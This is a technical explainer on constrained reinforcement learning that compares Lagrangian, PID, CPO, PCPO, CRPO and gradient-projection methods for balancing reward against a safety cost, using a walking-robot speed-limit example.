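# Balancing reward and safety in constrained reinforcement learning by gradient manipulation

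## What does constrained reinforcement learning ask for, and when do reward and safety conflict?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate on average. The agent must learn the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within the limit. Robotics and autonomous driving are the usual applications.

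Most current methods improve the agent in many small steps, each guided by a gradient, the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. Constrained reinforcement learning has one gradient for reward and another for safety, and they often point in opposing directions near the safety limit. Gradient-manipulation methods check for this conflict and change the step when they find it.

### A walking robot with a speed limit

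In several tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated test tasks, a robot earns more reward the faster it moves but incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. One of these robots is the walker, a pair of legs with six motorised joints. In the settings given in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), the walker's reward at each step is 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for the effort in its joints. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the walker falls, which ends it early. The speed limit is 2.3415, and the paper's appendices allow 25 steps above it per episode, though the main text gives 5.

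The walker's state is the position and velocity of its parts, and its action is a set of joint torques. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their sum is the return. Later rewards count for less, because every step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ for the same discounted sum taken over costs. The problem is then

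$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b .$$

A problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The number $b$ is the cost limit. It applies to the discounted sum, so a limit in steps per episode needs converting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 25 speeding steps in 1,000 becomes about 2.5.

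The limit applies only to the average. A walker that speeds for 250 steps in one episode out of ten, and never in the other nine, averages exactly 25 speeding steps per episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) contrasts this with limits on each step, where a slow stretch cannot make up for a fast one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions another option, replacing the expected cost with a measure of the worst outcomes, such as the average cost over the highest-cost few per cent of episodes.

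Any limit above zero also permits some unsafe events. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a method that aims at zero cost, also tests rival methods with a cost limit of 15. On the harder tasks, they gained a little reward and became clearly less safe. That may be a fair trade when the constraint is a speed limit, but it is harder to defend when the unsafe events are collisions.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping cost separate from reward stops an agent from earning high reward through harmful behaviour. This works only to the extent that the cost measures the right thing. When Li and colleagues gave a simulated car a smaller cost for lesser offences than for collisions, the car learned to drive off the road and incur the smaller cost instead of learning to avoid the crash.

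### Safe at the end, or safe while learning

A CMDP puts the limit on a policy but doesn't specify whether the limit applies only to the final policy or also to every policy the agent must run during training to collect data.

These demands can differ widely. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) introduced PCRPO, an early gradient-manipulation method for this problem, in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On one simulated walking task, they began to optimise safety only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would have spent those steps with nothing limiting its unsafe behaviour.

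Li and colleagues apply the safety limit to data collection as well as to the finished policy. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just produced, so a policy that meets the limit also meets it while collecting data, although early policies can still break it. Off-policy methods reuse old data and often gather new data with a variant of the policy that explores more, so the policy may test as safe while the variant collecting its data is unsafe.

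Wendl and colleagues describe a problem in which poor reward is tolerable during learning but safety must hold in every episode. This is difficult because the agent has to explore without initially knowing how the environment responds or what safety costs its actions incur. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent may be unable to tell whether a new policy is safe before running it. But if it runs only policies it already knows are safe, it may never see the data it needs to find the best one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses an extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. Any guarantee therefore requires a further assumption.

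The usual assumption is that the agent has a safe fallback policy. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent starts with a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and knows that cost. They prove that the agent can then keep every episode's policy within the limit with high probability, while its total shortfall in reward over $K$ episodes grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$. Their algorithm runs the fallback until it has enough data. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic estimate of cost is within the limit.

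If the agent knows only the cost of such a policy, not the policy itself, the guarantee is weaker. The net overshoot of the cost limit, summed over all episodes, stays below a fixed bound however long training runs. For the walker, a slow shuffle would work as the fallback. Its speed matters because the bound on lost reward grows as the fallback's cost approaches the limit. The proofs cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't apply to the walker, whose states and actions are continuous.

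### Two gradients and the angle between them

Suppose the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Learning means changing $\theta$, and the policy gradient is the direction of change that raises expected return fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The expectation is over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there. The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ measures how much better action $a$ does than the policy's average in state $s$. A step along this gradient makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely. Expected cost has a gradient of the same form, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages. Agents estimate both gradients from a batch of sampled steps, so the estimates are noisy.

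Call $g_r=\nabla_\theta J_r$ the reward gradient and $g_c=-\nabla_\theta J_c$ the safety gradient. With the minus sign, $g_c$ points where cost falls fastest, and each gradient points towards something desirable. For a small step of size $\alpha$ in any direction $v$,

$$J_r(\theta+\alpha v)-J_r(\theta)\approx\alpha\langle g_r,v\rangle,\qquad J_c(\theta+\alpha v)-J_c(\theta)\approx-\alpha\langle g_c,v\rangle,$$

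with an error that shrinks faster than $\alpha$ itself. The brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors make an angle below 90 degrees and negative when they make a larger one.

If the agent steps along the reward gradient, $v=g_r$, cost changes by about $-\alpha\|g_r\|\|g_c\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. A step along $g_c$ changes reward by about $\alpha\|g_r\|\|g_c\|\cos\varphi$. Gradient conflict means that $\varphi$ exceeds 90 degrees. The cosine is then negative, so to first order, a step along $g_r$ raises cost and a step along $g_c$ lowers reward.

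For example, a toy walker might have two parameters, the first setting how hard the legs push and the second how steadily the gait holds its pace. If $g_r=(3,1)$ and $g_c=(-2,1)$, their inner product is $-5$ and the angle between them is 135 degrees. A step of size 0.01 along $g_r$ raises reward by 0.10 and cost by 0.05, while the same step along $g_c$ lowers both by 0.05. Increasing only the second parameter, $v=(0,1)$, raises reward and lowers cost, because a steadier gait falls less and surges over the limit less often. Reward and cost can therefore both improve when the gradients conflict, but in a narrower range of directions. In the plane of the two gradients, these directions form a wedge $180-\varphi$ degrees wide, which is 45 degrees here.

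The original papers define $g_c$ with different signs, which can change the test for conflict. PCRPO uses the direction that lowers cost. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does too, defining $g_c=-\nabla V_c$ and testing for an angle above 90 degrees. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction that raises cost, so conflict means a positive inner product, or an angle below 90 degrees. Li and colleagues also use the cost-raising sign, but take gradients with respect to the robot's action instead of the network's parameters. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the cost-raising sign as well, but its conflict test compares one cost with another, so flipping both signs doesn't change the result.

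How often reward and safety conflict depends on the task and the stage of training. A walker that stays well below the speed limit incurs no cost, and small changes to its gait keep the cost at zero, so there is no safety gradient to conflict with the reward gradient. Li and colleagues saw this with a humanoid robot, where none of the rival methods got it walking fast enough to reach the limit and costs stayed near zero. In navigation tasks with scattered obstacles, they found conflict in fewer than 10 per cent of cases over the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2 per cent on a task of pushing an object. They counted a conflict when the combined exploration direction would lower reward or raise cost. By contrast, *SB-TRPO* reports that on a driving task in a circular arena, the updates of two other constrained methods were mostly at around 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, so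 to first order they gained no reward or lost some.

### Why the conflict cannot go away

Suppose training goes well and the policy reaches the best parameters that respect the limit. If the cost gradient does not vanish there, the policy satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. In words: the cost is within the limit; some non-negative weight $\lambda$ on safety exactly balances the pull of reward; and that weight is zero unless the limit is tight. In symbols,

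$$g_r+\lambda g_c=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad J_c\le b,\qquad \lambda\,(J_c-b)=0 .$$

If the optimum lies inside the limit, then $\lambda=0$ and the reward gradient is zero, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it lies on the limit and the reward gradient is nonzero there, then $g_r=-\lambda g_c$ with $\lambda>0$, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

The wedge gives the same result without the formula. If the angle were less than 180 degrees, a small step in some direction would both raise reward and lower cost, so the policy would not be optimal. At 180 degrees the wedge has closed, and the only directions that harm neither aim to first order are perpendicular to both gradients. The weight $\lambda$ is roughly the extra reward the policy could gain if the cost limit rose by one unit.

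So a method cannot remove the conflict and still reach such an optimum. As the policy approaches it, the angle between the reward and safety gradients widens towards 180 degrees, and the method can choose only how to update the policy along the way.

However, the angle between the gradients does not identify the right policy by itself. A Pareto-stationary point is a policy from which no small step improves both reward and cost, and a problem usually has many. For example, the best walkers under limits of 10, 25 and 100 speeding steps are all Pareto-stationary. The reward and cost gradients point in opposite directions at each of them, so the value of the cost is needed to tell which meets the limit in force. Fan and colleagues make the same point about gradient-manipulation methods in general, noting that two policies can have similar gradient directions but very different amounts of unused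 budget.

### The optimum uses the whole cost budget

Fan and colleagues, whose own method steers the policy towards the limit, prove that the optimum always lies on the limit under one condition. Their result applies to CMDPs with finitely many states and actions and at least one safe policy. If every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost breaks the limit, then every constrained optimum has $J_c=b$ exactly.

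The walker almost certainly meets the condition. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), the speed limits in these tasks are half the top speed that the robot reaches after a million steps of ordinary training without costs. A walker trained only to maximize reward will therefore run well above the limit.

The proof uses a policy's occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of discounted time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in $\rho$, because each is a sum over state-action pairs weighted by $\rho$. Any mixture of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, which we can recover by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total time spent in $s$.

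Suppose, then, that some constrained optimum $\pi^*$ leaves part of the budget unused, so that $J_c(\pi^*)<b$. Let $\pi_r$ be a policy that maximises reward regardless of cost. By assumption $J_c(\pi_r)>b$. It must also earn strictly more reward than $\pi^*$, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would be a safe reward maximiser, and there are none. Mix the two occupancy measures with weight $m$ on $\pi_r$. For any $m>0$ the mixture earns more reward than $\pi^*$, and its cost stays within the limit as long as

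$$m\le\frac{b-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r)-J_c(\pi^*)},$$

which is a positive number. The mixture is therefore a safe policy that beats the supposed optimum, a contradiction.

In an invented example that counts plain steps per episode, the careful walker speeds for 15 steps against a limit of 25, while the sprinter speeds for 915 and earns 1,800 more reward. The largest safe weight on the sprinter is $10/900$, or $1/90$. The mixture with that weight uses all 25 steps and earns 20 more reward than the careful walker.

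The argument relies on mixing policies, which is not directly possible with neural networks because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds when the network can represent a policy as good as the best safe one. Even then, it applies only to the global optimum, and training may settle at a local optimum elsewhere. Wendl and colleagues, whose theory covers continuous states and actions, assume instead that the optimal policy lies strictly inside the limit. They allow its gap to the limit to be arbitrarily small, so the two accounts differ little in practice, but the gap is exactly zero in a finite problem that meets Fan and colleagues' condition.

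## How did earlier methods trade reward against safety?

When the reward and safety gradients conflict, a method needs a rule for how much of each to follow. The simplest rule is to subtract a fixed penalty, a constant times the cost, from the reward and then train as usual. The constant is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and imposed a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. With the constant set to 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred a very high cost, while at 5 it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

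The methods that gradient manipulation builds on replace this constant with a rule that responds to the measured cost.

### The Lagrangian method and its lag

The Lagrangian method learns the penalty during training. It keeps a weight $\lambda$, the multiplier, and alternates two updates:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_{k-1}+\eta_\lambda\,(J_c(\pi_k)-b)\big),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,(g_r+\lambda_k\,g_c).$$

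Here $\eta_\lambda$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first update raises the multiplier when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. The second moves the policy along the reward gradient plus $\lambda_k$ times the safety gradient. If both updates converge, the policy satisfies the KKT conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The usual versions are PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, named after two standard training algorithms that keep each policy update small.

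The multiplier lags behind the current cost because it reflects the excess cost accumulated so far. In an invented example, the walker may speed for up to 25 steps per episode. In each update, the reward term adds 10 speeding steps and the safety term removes $10\lambda$, so cost holds steady when $\lambda=1$. The walker starts at the limit with $\lambda=0$, and $\eta_\lambda=0.05$.

| Update | Speeding steps | Multiplier |
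|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 17.7 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 27.7 | 0.14 |

Cost overshoots the limit, reaching 40 before the multiplier passes 1. By update 4, cost has almost returned to the limit, but the multiplier is at its peak and keeps pushing cost down. The walker then moves more slowly than it needs to for several updates, until the multiplier has fallen and cost rises above the limit again.

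*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports such oscillation or overshoot in most tasks of Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the table. Raising $\eta_\lambda$ made the swings smaller and shorter, but too high a value reduced reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. The multiplier's starting value also matters. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000, their simplest robots stayed within the limit but could lose much of their reward.

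### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers would recognise the Lagrangian update as integral control, which adjusts a setting according to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Write $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-b$ for the current excess and $I_k=\max(0,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)$ for the accumulated excess. The multiplier is then

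$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\max\big(0,\,J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big).$$

The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, rises and falls immediately with the current excess. The derivative term, with gain $K_D$, responds whenever cost is rising, so it can restrain the policy before cost reaches the limit. Setting both gains to zero recovers the ordinary Lagrangian method.

In the walker example, $K_I=0.05$ matches the old update. With $K_P=0.05$ added, the number of speeding steps becomes 25, 35, 35, 30, 25, 22.5, 22.5, 23.8 and 25, then stays within one step of the limit. The peak excess falls from 15 steps to 10, and the undershoot from about 14 steps to 2.5.

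Stooke and colleagues found similar damping on their robots over a wide range of integral gains, without the loss of reward that a fast multiplier causes. If every reward is ten times larger, the right multiplier is also ten times larger, so gains tuned for one reward scale don't suit another. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

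Later tests of PID control were less favorable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. PID control reduces the lag, but it has three settings to tune instead of one. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), results depended heavily on one of these, the derivative gain, and the best value varied by task. When a car had to push an object, a gain of 1 gave an average cost of 35 and a gain of 0.001 gave 121. When the same car had to press buttons, a gain of 1 was the worst of the three tested, with an average cost of 114 against 68 for a gain of 0.1.

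### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, carries no multiplier over from one update to the next. At each update it solves a small problem around the current policy. With $x$ for the change in parameters, the problem is

$$\max_x\ \langle g_r,x\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-\langle g_c,x\rangle\le b,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x\le\delta .$$

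The first constraint keeps a straight-line approximation of the cost within the limit. The second defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for that approximation to be reasonable. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in parameters changes the action probabilities, and $\delta$ caps the total change.

If the best reward step inside the trust region keeps the predicted cost within the limit, CPO takes it. If that step would exceed the limit but a safe step exists, CPO moves in the direction $H^{-1}(g_r+\nu g_c)$, with $\nu$ chosen so that the predicted cost equals the limit. This $\nu$ weights the cost gradient as the multiplier does, but CPO recomputes it from the current gradients at each step, so it doesn't lag.

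The two-parameter walker from the previous section had $g_r=(3,1)$ and $g_c=(-2,1)$. Suppose it is exactly at the cost limit and $H$ is the identity matrix. Then $\nu=1$ and the direction is $(1,2)$, which is perpendicular to $g_c$. To first order, a step in this direction raises reward and leaves cost unchanged.

Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost back under it. CPO then takes a recovery step, moving along $H^{-1}g_c$ as far as the trust region allows without considering reward. After either kind of step, a line search shortens the move if the estimated constraints don't hold.

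CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot, provided that the problem had a solution:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, which are among the settings in *RECREG* (2026), the factor multiplying $\epsilon$ is about 1,400, while the walker's discounted limit is about 2.5.

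When Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on running in a circle and on gathering apples while avoiding bombs, it kept cost close to the limit, much closer than its bound guaranteed. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it earlier in training. On the circle task, its cost spiked after the four-legged robot learned to run, around iteration 350, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

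*SB-TRPO* illustrates a weakness of the recovery step with a tiny problem whose cost limit is zero. The agent can earn reward only by going through a second state, where one action risks a cost and another is safe. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But if the starting policy mixes its actions, CPO never raises the probability of entering the second state, because that would also raise the chance of taking the risky action. The agent ends up safe but earns less reward than it could have.

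### Projecting the policy back onto the safe set

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the separate recovery step by splitting every update in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes the best reward step $x_r$ inside the trust region and ignores cost. If the predicted cost of the resulting policy is over the limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets it. If "nearest" means ordinary distance between parameters, this second move is

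$$x_c=\frac{\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k)-\langle g_c,x_r\rangle-b\big)}{\|g_c\|^2}\;g_c .$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit after the reward step. The trust region doesn't restrict the second move, so the method can make that move even when the policy starts far above the limit. However, the worst-case bound loosens as the starting excess grows. The nearest policy can also be defined as the one that changes action probabilities the least. Yang and colleagues found that this version improved reward more steadily, while the version with ordinary distance kept to the limit better.

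PCPO projects a policy onto a set of policies, and how far the policy moves depends on the cost. Gradient projection instead removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other, so it depends only on the gradients. The table shows the difference on the toy walker. It compares PCPO, using a reward step of size 0.01, with a step of the same size along the projected reward gradient, which is $(1,2)$.

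| Cost before the update | PCPO: change in reward and cost | Projected reward gradient: change in reward and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 below the limit | +0.10 and +0.05 | +0.05 and 0 |
| 0.02 below the limit | +0.07 and +0.02 | +0.05 and 0 |
| On the limit | +0.05 and 0 | +0.05 and 0 |
| 0.10 above the limit | −0.05 and −0.10 | +0.05 and 0 |

PCPO and gradient projection agree only when the cost is exactly at the limit. When the cost is below the limit, PCPO lets it rise in exchange for reward, while gradient projection gives up reward to avoid an increase that the limit would have allowed. When the cost is above the limit, PCPO gives up as much reward as it must to return to the limit, while the projected reward gradient does not reduce the excess. A method based on gradient projection therefore needs some other way to take the cost limit into account.

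### CRPO and its alternating steps

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) is a primal method that drops both the multiplier and the local optimisation problem. At each iteration, it estimates the cost of the current policy. If the estimate is at most $b+\eta$, where $\eta$ is now a small tolerance rather than a step size, CRPO takes one step solely to raise reward; otherwise, it takes one step solely to lower cost. When training ends, it returns a policy picked at random from those that passed the cost test.

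CRPO's rule is an extreme form of the Lagrangian method. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian objective is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact solution for the multiplier is zero when the policy is within the safety limit and the largest allowed value when it exceeds the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response. CRPO switches the policy update in the same all-or-nothing way.

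CRPO's advantage is that it responds faster. In the Lagrangian example, the multiplier was still pushing cost down at update 5, when the walker was already seven steps under the limit. CRPO would have returned to improving reward as soon as the cost test passed. Xu and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging a two-link arm, each with two constraints. They set the tolerance to 0.5 and used the best-tuned multiplier step size for the primal-dual method. CRPO got within the limits much sooner and then kept costs almost exactly at them, while the primal-dual method enforced them too strongly or too weakly. They also prove that CRPO converges to the best safe policy under certain conditions.

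The drawback appears near the limit. For example, the toy walker might start 0.06 below it, with a tolerance of 0.02 and a step size of 0.01. A reward step raises reward by 0.10 and cost by 0.05, and a cost step lowers both by 0.05.

| Iteration | Cost relative to limit | Step taken | Total reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | Reward | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.01 | Reward | 0.20 |
| 3 | +0.04 | Cost | 0.15 |
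| 4 | −0.01 | Reward | 0.25 |
| 5 | +0.04 | Cost | 0.20 |
| 6 | −0.01 | Reward | 0.30 |
| 7 | +0.04 | Cost | 0.25 |

From the second iteration on, CRPO alternates between reward steps and cost steps on the walker. Each cost step loses half the reward gained by the step before it, and every second policy is over the limit. A reward step and a cost step together move the parameters by $0.01\times(1,2)$, the same move that CPO would make in a single update on the limit. CRPO therefore needs two batches of data for a move that CPO would make with one. The ratio of cost steps to reward steps, here one to one, has the same role as CPO's $\nu$.

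The waste grows as the policy approaches the optimum, because the angle between the reward and cost gradients widens towards 180 degrees. Once the gradients point in opposite directions, a cost step moves the policy back along the path of a reward step. Gu and colleagues argue that these conflicts can make exploration unsafe and waste samples, and they designed PCRPO to make the switching between reward and cost steps less abrupt. Smaller steps also reduce the oscillation, but they slow learning. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CRPO tracked the constraint limit almost exactly, which suggests that the oscillation need not be large. The main objections to CRPO are therefore wasted data and constraint violations during training.

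### Which methods are still standard baselines?

Recent papers still use all of these methods as baselines. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are the most common, and *KFCPO* (2025), *SteinGate* (2026) and *RECREG* include all three. *KFCPO* and *SteinGate* also include PCPO. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) includes PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and CRPO among the seven safe methods for its new benchmark.

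*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tests four of the older methods on the same Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the final return, with the final cost in brackets, for two walking robots and a simple robot that must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 1,729 (18.5) |
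| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,213 (18.3) | 4,706 (14.7) |
| Point robot, goals | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.8 (27.1) |

The comparison comes from a paper that introduces a competing method, and each figure summarises only five runs, so only the large gaps deserve much weight. PCPO earned far less reward than CPO on both walking robots, although Yang and colleagues had originally reported that it earned about 15 per cent more than earlier methods, with less than a third as many violations. PID control matched the plain Lagrangian method on the walking robots but did much worse on the goal task. In the CRAX tests, which used ten runs per task and 500 million training steps per run, none of the seven safe methods led across all the tasks.

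## What does projecting conflicting gradients do?

CRPO's reward and cost steps partly undo each other near the limit, although a single well-chosen step can often improve both. The problem of finding such a step came up earlier in engineering design, where a change should improve several criteria at once, and in multi-task learning, where an update to a shared network should help every task. Constrained reinforcement learning took gradient projection from this work.

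To compare the methods, take $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$, which are 135 degrees apart. For an update direction $d$, $\langle g_r,d\rangle$ is the first-order rise in reward per unit of step size, and $\langle g_c,d\rangle$ is the corresponding fall in cost. The obvious choice for $d$ is the average of the two gradients, $(0.5,0.5)$, which raises reward by 1 and leaves cost unchanged. If the reward gradient were any longer, the average would raise cost.

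### MGDA takes the shortest average

In *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, Désidéri (2012) gave a general way to find a direction that improves every objective. MGDA considers all weighted averages of the gradients and picks the shortest:

$$d=w\,g_r+(1-w)\,g_c,\qquad w=\arg\min_{0\le w\le 1}\big\|w\,g_r+(1-w)\,g_c\big\|^2 .$$

For two conflicting gradients the solution is

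$$w=\frac{\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_r-g_c\|^2}.$$

In the example, $w=(2+2)/10=0.4$ and $d=(0.2,0.6)$. This direction raises reward by 0.4 and lowers cost by 0.4.

The two gains are equal whenever the gradients conflict. If we draw both gradients as arrows from the origin, their weighted averages form the line segment between the tips. The shortest average ends at the point of the segment nearest the origin, so it is perpendicular to the segment and has the same inner product with both gradients. That inner product is $\|d\|^2$. For any number of objectives, *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses the more general fact that each one gains at least $\|d\|^2$. MGDA is therefore cautious. As *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) sets out, the same direction also solves

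$$\max_d\ \Big[\min\big(\langle g_r,d\rangle,\langle g_c,d\rangle\big)-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\Big],$$

which means that it does as much as possible for whichever objective gains less.

If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the segment between them passes through the origin, so $d=0$ and MGDA stops at a Pareto-stationary policy. Désidéri's earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, treated this as the end of a cooperative phase, after which the designer could either end the optimization or begin a competitive phase that improves one criterion while worsening another. MGDA has no cost limit to determine which criterion to favor.

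*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted MGDA to deep networks. It introduced a solver that can handle a very large number of parameters and an approximation that avoids computing a separate gradient for each task.

### PCGrad projects each gradient

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between gradients does no harm by itself, because the average gradient is still the right direction for the combined objective. They expect trouble when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the objectives curve sharply, so that the gradients are accurate only over a short distance. A step then improves the dominant task less than predicted and harms the other more than predicted.

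Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), removes the conflict. Write $q$ for the inner product $\langle g_r,g_c\rangle$. If $q$ is negative, PCGrad replaces each gradient with its projection:

$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{q}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{q}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

The method then adds the two projections, or adds the original gradients if they don't conflict. In the example, $g_r^+=(1,1)$, perpendicular to $g_c$, and $g_c^+=(0,1)$, perpendicular to $g_r$. Averaging the projections instead of adding them gives $(0.5,1)$, which is half the step in the same direction. This step raises reward by 1, as much as the plain average does, and also lowers cost by 0.5.

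This works because $g_r^+$ and $g_c^+$ lie along the two edges of the wedge of harmless directions, so any average of them is inside the wedge. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) applies this idea to any number of objectives by projecting each gradient onto the set of harmless directions before averaging.

The size of each gain follows in a few lines. Let $g=\tfrac12(g_r^++g_c^+)$ and let $\theta$ be the angle between the original gradients. Since $g_c^+$ is perpendicular to $g_r$, it contributes nothing to reward, so

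$$\langle g_r,g\rangle=\tfrac12\langle g_r,g_r^+\rangle=\tfrac12\Big(\|g_r\|^2-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle^2}{\|g_c\|^2}\Big)=\tfrac12\|g_r\|^2\big(1-\cos^2\theta\big)=\tfrac12\|g_r\|^2\sin^2\theta .$$

The same argument gives $\langle g_c,g\rangle=\tfrac12\|g_c\|^2\sin^2\theta$, so each objective gains half its squared gradient length times $\sin^2\theta$. In the example, $\sin^2\theta=0.5$, so the gain is $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot0.5=1$ for reward and $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot0.5=0.5$ for safety.

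Neither gain can be negative, but both shrink as the angle between the gradients widens from 90 towards 180 degrees. At 150 degrees, each gain is a quarter of what gradients of the same lengths would give at 90 degrees, and at 170 degrees it is 3 per cent. The angle approaches 180 degrees near a constrained optimum that lies on the limit, so projection takes its smallest steps there.

Projection can also be written as a choice of weights. Rearranging the formulas, as Yu and colleagues do in one of their proofs, gives

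$$g=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\theta\,\frac{\|g_c\|}{\|g_r\|}\Big)g_r+\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\theta\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}\Big)g_c ,$$

which in the example is $0.75\,g_r+1\,g_c$. The Lagrangian method would move in the same direction if its multiplier happened to be $4/3$. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) accordingly describes PCGrad as a rescaling of the losses that changes at every step. Unlike a Lagrangian multiplier, these weights don't respond to the cost.

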